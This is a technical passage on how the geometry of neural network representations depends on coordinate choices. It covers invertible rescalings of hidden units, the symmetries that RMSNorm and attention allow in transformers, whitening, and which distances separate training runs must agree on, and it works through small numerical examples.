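Two networks can compute the same function and still have different pullback metrics. Let h be a hidden activation and W the weights that the next layer applies to it. Now replace h by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and W by WA⁻¹. The next layer receives WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, as before, so no output changes. But the Jacobian from the input to the hidden layer goes from J to AJ. With Euclidean length in the hidden layer, the metric becomes

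(AJ)^T (AJ) = J^T A^T A J.

If we multiply the third unit's activation by ten in the three-unit network and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the rows of G at the origin change from (5, 1) and (1, 2) to (104, 100) and (100, 101). The area factor rises from 3 to √504 ≈ 22.4, and the angle between the images of x and y falls from 72 degrees to 13. A researcher who used that angle to judge how separately the layer encodes x and y would reach opposite conclusions about two networks that produce the same output for every input.

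We would also get the metric J^T A^T A J by keeping the network fixed and changing the target metric H from the identity to A^T A. If we change the coordinates and also replace H with (A⁻¹)^T H A⁻¹, G stays the same. The objection is therefore to using Euclidean length in whatever coordinates the network happens to have, not to pulling back a metric.

### How much the geometry can move

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how coordinate changes affect cosine similarity and nearest neighbours. Cain trained a small network on handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix and adjusted the classifier's weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, and no logit moved by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.13 on average.

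Cain also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.72. Cain concludes that about 28% of the neighbours changed, but two lists of ten with this overlap have about 8.4 entries in common, so the figure is closer to 16%.

In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, cosine similarity changed by only 0.05, and the overlap was again 0.72. Cain then varied the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. Cosine similarities stayed the same when the condition number was 1, but when it was 20 they changed by about 0.08, and 37% of the activations had a different nearest neighbour.

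These matrices do not preserve angles, so some change was certain before the experiments were run. The experiments show roughly how large the change is for matrices that Cain chose and for one layer of two small networks. They give no evidence that training would produce coordinates as different as these.

### What survives every change

Wentworth's *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* goes further and allows any smooth invertible change of coordinates, linear or not, at both ends of a layer. At a single point, such changes multiply J on the left and right by invertible matrices, which can turn J into any other matrix of the same size and rank, so rank is the only local structure that survives. Beyond a single point, topology also survives, such as whether the inputs that share an output form a line, a circle or several separate pieces.

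Researchers make a non-linear change of coordinates when they record units after the activation function instead of before it. Before tanh, the three units are 2x, y and x + y, so J is constant and the area factor is 3 everywhere. After tanh, the factor falls from 3 at the origin to 0.07 at (2, 0). Recording after tanh makes sense because the next layer's weights act on those values, but this network's whole pattern of magnification depends on that choice.

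Wentworth does not expect rank and topology to explain most of what goes on in a network. For example, sparsity is uninformative if one can always choose coordinates that make a layer sparse. Wentworth therefore looks for reasons to restrict the allowed coordinate changes and finds some in the network's architecture.

### When the pattern of volume survives

Linear changes do less damage, because one matrix A has to serve for every input. Suppose the source has at least as many dimensions as the target and J has full rank. The volume factor is then the product of J's singular values, which equals √det(JJ^T). After the change it is

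√det(A J J^T A^T) = |det A| √det(JJ^T).

The number |det A| is the same for every input, so all volumes change by the same factor. If one region's volume factor was twice another's before the change, it is still twice as large afterwards.

One of the main results on image classifiers is that ResNet-34 has ridges of high volume near its decision boundaries. Because the network has more inputs than features, these ridges would remain after any linear change of its features, provided that J has full rank at all the images compared. A non-linear change need not preserve them, which may be why Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found a dip instead of a ridge with SimCLR.

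With more hidden units than inputs, rescaling a unit can change which regions the network magnifies more. The squared area factor is a sum over pairs of units, and rescaling a unit changes the weight of every pair that contains it. In the ReLU version of the three-unit network, the area factor is 2 where only the first and third units are on, and 1 where only the second and third are on. If we multiply the second unit by ten, the factor stays at 2 in the first region and rises to 10 in the other. The region that the network seemed to magnify less is now magnified five times as much as the first.

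The singular values of A limit how far the pattern can shift. With d inputs, A multiplies the volume factor by at least the product of its d smallest singular values and at most the product of its d largest. In this example the two products are 1 and 10, so a contrast of more than tenfold between two regions could not have reversed. In high dimensions the limit is too loose to help much. The MNIST network has 784 inputs and 2000 hidden units, so stretching 784 of the hidden directions by only 1% could change a contrast by a factor of up to 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400.

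Null directions survive in either case, because AJv is zero exactly when Jv is zero.

### Metrics pulled back from the output

Changing a hidden layer's coordinates has no effect on the metric pulled back from the output to the input. Let J be the Jacobian from the input to the hidden layer, B the Jacobian from the hidden layer to the output, and A the Jacobian of the coordinate change. The change turns J into AJ and B into BA⁻¹, so the product BA⁻¹AJ is still BJ.

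At the hidden layer itself, the matrix G = B^T H B becomes (A⁻¹)^T G A⁻¹. A step v in the old coordinates corresponds to Av in the new ones, and its squared length is

(Av)^T (A⁻¹)^T G A⁻¹ (Av) = v^T G v.

Corresponding steps therefore keep their lengths, but the eigenvalues of G change. In the two-class example, the readout weights for the logit difference are (1, 0, 1), and the Fisher metric on the hidden layer at the origin has one non-zero eigenvalue, 0.5, with eigenvector (1, 0, 1). After we multiply the third unit by ten, the weights and the eigenvector are both (1, 0, 0.1), and the eigenvalue is about 0.25. In the old coordinates, this new "most sensitive" direction is (1, 0, 0.01), which hardly involves the third unit. The direction changes because the top eigenvector has the greatest effect per unit of Euclidean length in the source space, and rescaling a unit changes Euclidean lengths.

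The same goes for condition numbers, effective ranks and other measures of how unevenly G weights different directions. Wang and colleagues found that G in GPT-2 Small differs from the closest multiple of the identity by more than 97% at every layer they tested. But wherever G has no null directions, choosing A = G^(1/2) turns G into the identity at that activation. A single linear change can do this at every activation only if G is the same everywhere, so variation in G across activations is better evidence of a non-Euclidean geometry than its shape at one point.

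In coordinates where G is the identity, steering along the gradient of the concept score is already the best first-order step. The advantage of a Fisher step over a flat one therefore depends partly on the model's coordinates.

Adding αI to G makes the solution depend on the coordinates again, because αI in the new coordinates corresponds to αA^T A in the old ones, where A is the matrix that converts old coordinates to new. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested this on 12 prompts in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Picozzi solved (G + αI)x = q at the last activation before the output weights, solved it again after coordinate changes with condition numbers up to 100, and converted the answers back. When the identity matrix was transformed along with G, the answers agreed to within about one part in a trillion.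 When it was left as the identity in the new coordinates, the median relative error was 1.23, so the typical error was larger than the original solution.

Wang and colleagues tie α to the eigenvalues of G, so rescaling all the activations by the same factor does not affect their solution, but stretching some directions more than others does.

### The units of the input

We can also change the coordinates of the source space. If we record x in units a tenth as large, a step of one unit covers a tenth of the distance, so the column of J for x shrinks tenfold, and so does the area factor at every point. At the origin, it falls from 3 to 0.3. An area factor therefore means little without the units of the inputs, although the ratios between area factors at different points stay the same in this case.

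Rescaling the input coordinates may change the pattern of volume when the source has more dimensions than the target. With the two-class logit difference as the target, the network stretches its one non-null direction by 3.16 at the origin and 0.70 at (1, 0), a ratio of 4.5. With x in the smaller units, the ratio is 2.5. ResNet-34 also has more input dimensions than features. No linear change of its features can alter the pattern of volume, but rescaling the red, green and blue pixel values by different amounts could.

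The geometry of the hidden representation also depends on how a variable enters the network. Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that this geometry would generally be different if their angle θ traced a slightly distorted circle, with (1 + 0.1 sin θ) cos θ in place of cos θ. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compare two networks on the same inputs, which removes the dependence on input coordinates but not on each network's hidden coordinates.

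The table lists what each kind of linear change does. "Same" means unchanged for corresponding steps. The rows on volume assume that J has full rank.

| Quantity | Any invertible change of hidden coordinates | Rotation of hidden coordinates | Change of input units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and null directions | Same | Same | Same |
| Lengths and angles of input steps, Euclidean hidden target | Change | Same | Same |
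| Volume factor, more hidden units than inputs | Pattern can change | Same | One constant factor |
| Volume factor, more inputs than hidden units | One constant factor | Same | Pattern can change |
| Lengths of input steps, output target | Same | Same | Same |
| Lengths of hidden steps, output target | Same | Same | Same |
| Eigenvalues of the output metric on the hidden layer | Change | Same | Same |
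| Steering direction with αI added | Changes | Same | Same |

### Which changes an architecture allows

So far A could be any invertible matrix, but most choices of A would require an extra linear step that the original architecture lacks. For example, no choice of incoming weights makes a tanh unit output 10 tanh(x + y). Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, cites a 1992 result by Sussmann for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units. The function such a network computes determines its weights, except that one can reorder the units and flip their signs, neither of which affects Euclidean length.

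ReLU allows more coordinate changes because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten gives an ordinary ReLU network with the same function. This rescaling is enough to produce the reversal in the ReLU example above, so the objection applies there in full. The objection fails for GELU because, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes, rescaling around a GELU changes the function.

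In a transformer, which coordinate changes the weights can undo depends on where one measures. The residual stream is the activation that each layer reads and adds to. In many language models, each layer reads it through RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size. Leaving out constants, RMSNorm turns h into h/‖h‖. If we replace h with Ah, it produces Ah/‖Ah‖, and undoing A gives h/‖Ah‖. Fixed weights can correct the difference only if ‖Ah‖/‖h‖ is the same for every h, which means A must be a rotation or reflection times a constant.

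*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this symmetry, and *ARO* (2026) explains that the embeddings, every layer and the output weights must share the same rotation. Lengths in the residual stream then either stay the same or all scale by the same factor, and angles do not change.

Real models restrict coordinate changes further, because RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Sweeney proves that if the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that leave them in place are those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs. Absorbing the gains into the neighbouring weights makes arbitrary rotations possible. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, allows reordering and flipping all the signs together. In seven models, permitted changes moved the logits by at most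 0.00013, which is rounding error, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by 106.

Richards's areas and rotations in Gemma 2 2B, measured in the residual stream, are therefore fairly safe from the objection, but a metric pulled back from inside an attention head is not. The head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, so a change in the keys can undo any invertible change in the queries. The head's values and output weights have the same freedom, according to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, restrict the changes to queries and keys. But *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that one can still rescale the queries and keys, that the freedom in the values remains, and that one can also rescale individual units in the SwiGLU feed-forward blocks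 of Llama-style models.

Euclidean length may not be the right measure even where the architecture allows only harmless changes. If we add a copy of the third tanh unit and split the original's outgoing weights equally between the two, the function stays the same, but G at the origin now has the rows (6, 2) and (2, 3), and the area factor is 3.74 instead of 3. Sussmann's result does not cover this network because it has a redundant unit. A commenter on Wentworth's essay makes a similar point about ReLU networks. Their weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling except in degenerate cases, and there are reasons to think that training pushes real networks close to those cases.

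### Fixing the coordinates

One way out is to choose coordinates by a rule that gives the same geometry whichever ones we start from. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction over a dataset. If Σ is their covariance matrix, whitening amounts to using H = Σ⁻¹ as the target metric. Under a change of coordinates, Σ becomes AΣA^T, and

(AJ)^T (AΣA^T)⁻¹ (AJ) = J^T Σ⁻¹ J.

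This pullback metric is therefore the same in all linear coordinates, and one can compare it across networks of any architecture.

The convention ignores how later layers use the activation. In Cain's digits network, the eigenvalues of Σ ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the least variable direction about 49 times as much as the most variable one, even if its variation is only noise. This distortion is larger than the one in the CIFAR10 network, where a condition number of 20 changed over a third of the nearest neighbours. The metric also depends on the dataset, and a non-linear change of coordinates still alters it.

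Training with weight decay also narrows the choice of coordinates, because penalising the sum of the squared weights favours ReLU units whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. In a ReLU version of the two-class example, the third unit has incoming norm 1.41 and outgoing norm 1, so weight decay would multiply its activation by about 0.84 rather than by ten.

Picozzi found some evidence that separate training runs produce related geometries. For ten language models with different architectures, he ranked pairs of texts by how far apart each model places them. The average correlation between models' rankings was 0.62 when distances were based on activations in a middle layer, and 0.88 when they were based on predictions. The first figure would be surprising if each model's coordinates were an arbitrary choice among all invertible changes, though a ranking of distances can also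 survive moderate distortion. The coordinates that training produced are arguably part of what there is to explain about a particular network, but they are not relevant to claims about the function it computes.

### Distances that training runs must agree on

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, ask which distances are identifiable, meaning that any two models that fit the data equally well must agree on them. Their models turn a latent vector into data through a decoder and added noise. They compare two models that generate exactly the same distribution of data, and assume that

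- the latent space is compact,
- neither decoder sends two latent vectors to the same output,
- neither decoder's Jacobian has null directions, and
- both decoders cover the same surface in the data space.

Each latent vector in one model then has exactly one counterpart in the other that decodes to the same output. A path and its counterpart therefore decode to the same path on the surface and have the same pullback length. Angles, volumes, curvature and geodesic distances also agree, even if the relation between the two latent spaces is non-linear. Euclidean distances between latent vectors can be identifiable only if the surface is flat.

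To test this, they trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Relative to their averages, geodesic distances varied less between runs than Euclidean distances, both for MNIST digits and for photographs of faces. The digit models satisfied the theorem's assumptions. The face models were not guaranteed to map different latent vectors to different outputs, as the theorem requires, so the benefit seems to extend somewhat beyond the theorem.

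The significance test takes the expected result as its null hypothesis, so the p-value of 1.00 cannot confirm that result. The t-statistics, −8.6 and −22.3, would be strong evidence for it if the test were reversed. Some of the Euclidean variation could come from differences in overall scale between runs, which dividing each model's distances by their average would remove.

The theorem works because both models share the data space and its metric. It doesn't help when the input is the source and the hidden layer is the target, because the hidden layer's metric is then the one in dispute. The same reasoning applies when the hidden layer is the source and the output is the target, but the assumptions often fail. A ten-class classifier with 512 features maps many activations to the same output, so an activation in one network has no unique counterpart in another. Separate training runs also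 never produce exactly the same function.

Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose the metric on the output, but they argue that most data come with units of measurement that make the choice easier. A distance also needs more than consistency between training runs to be useful. Their example is a distance that is 0 between a latent vector and itself and 1 between any two different vectors. It would be the same in every run, but it contains no information about which inputs are similar.
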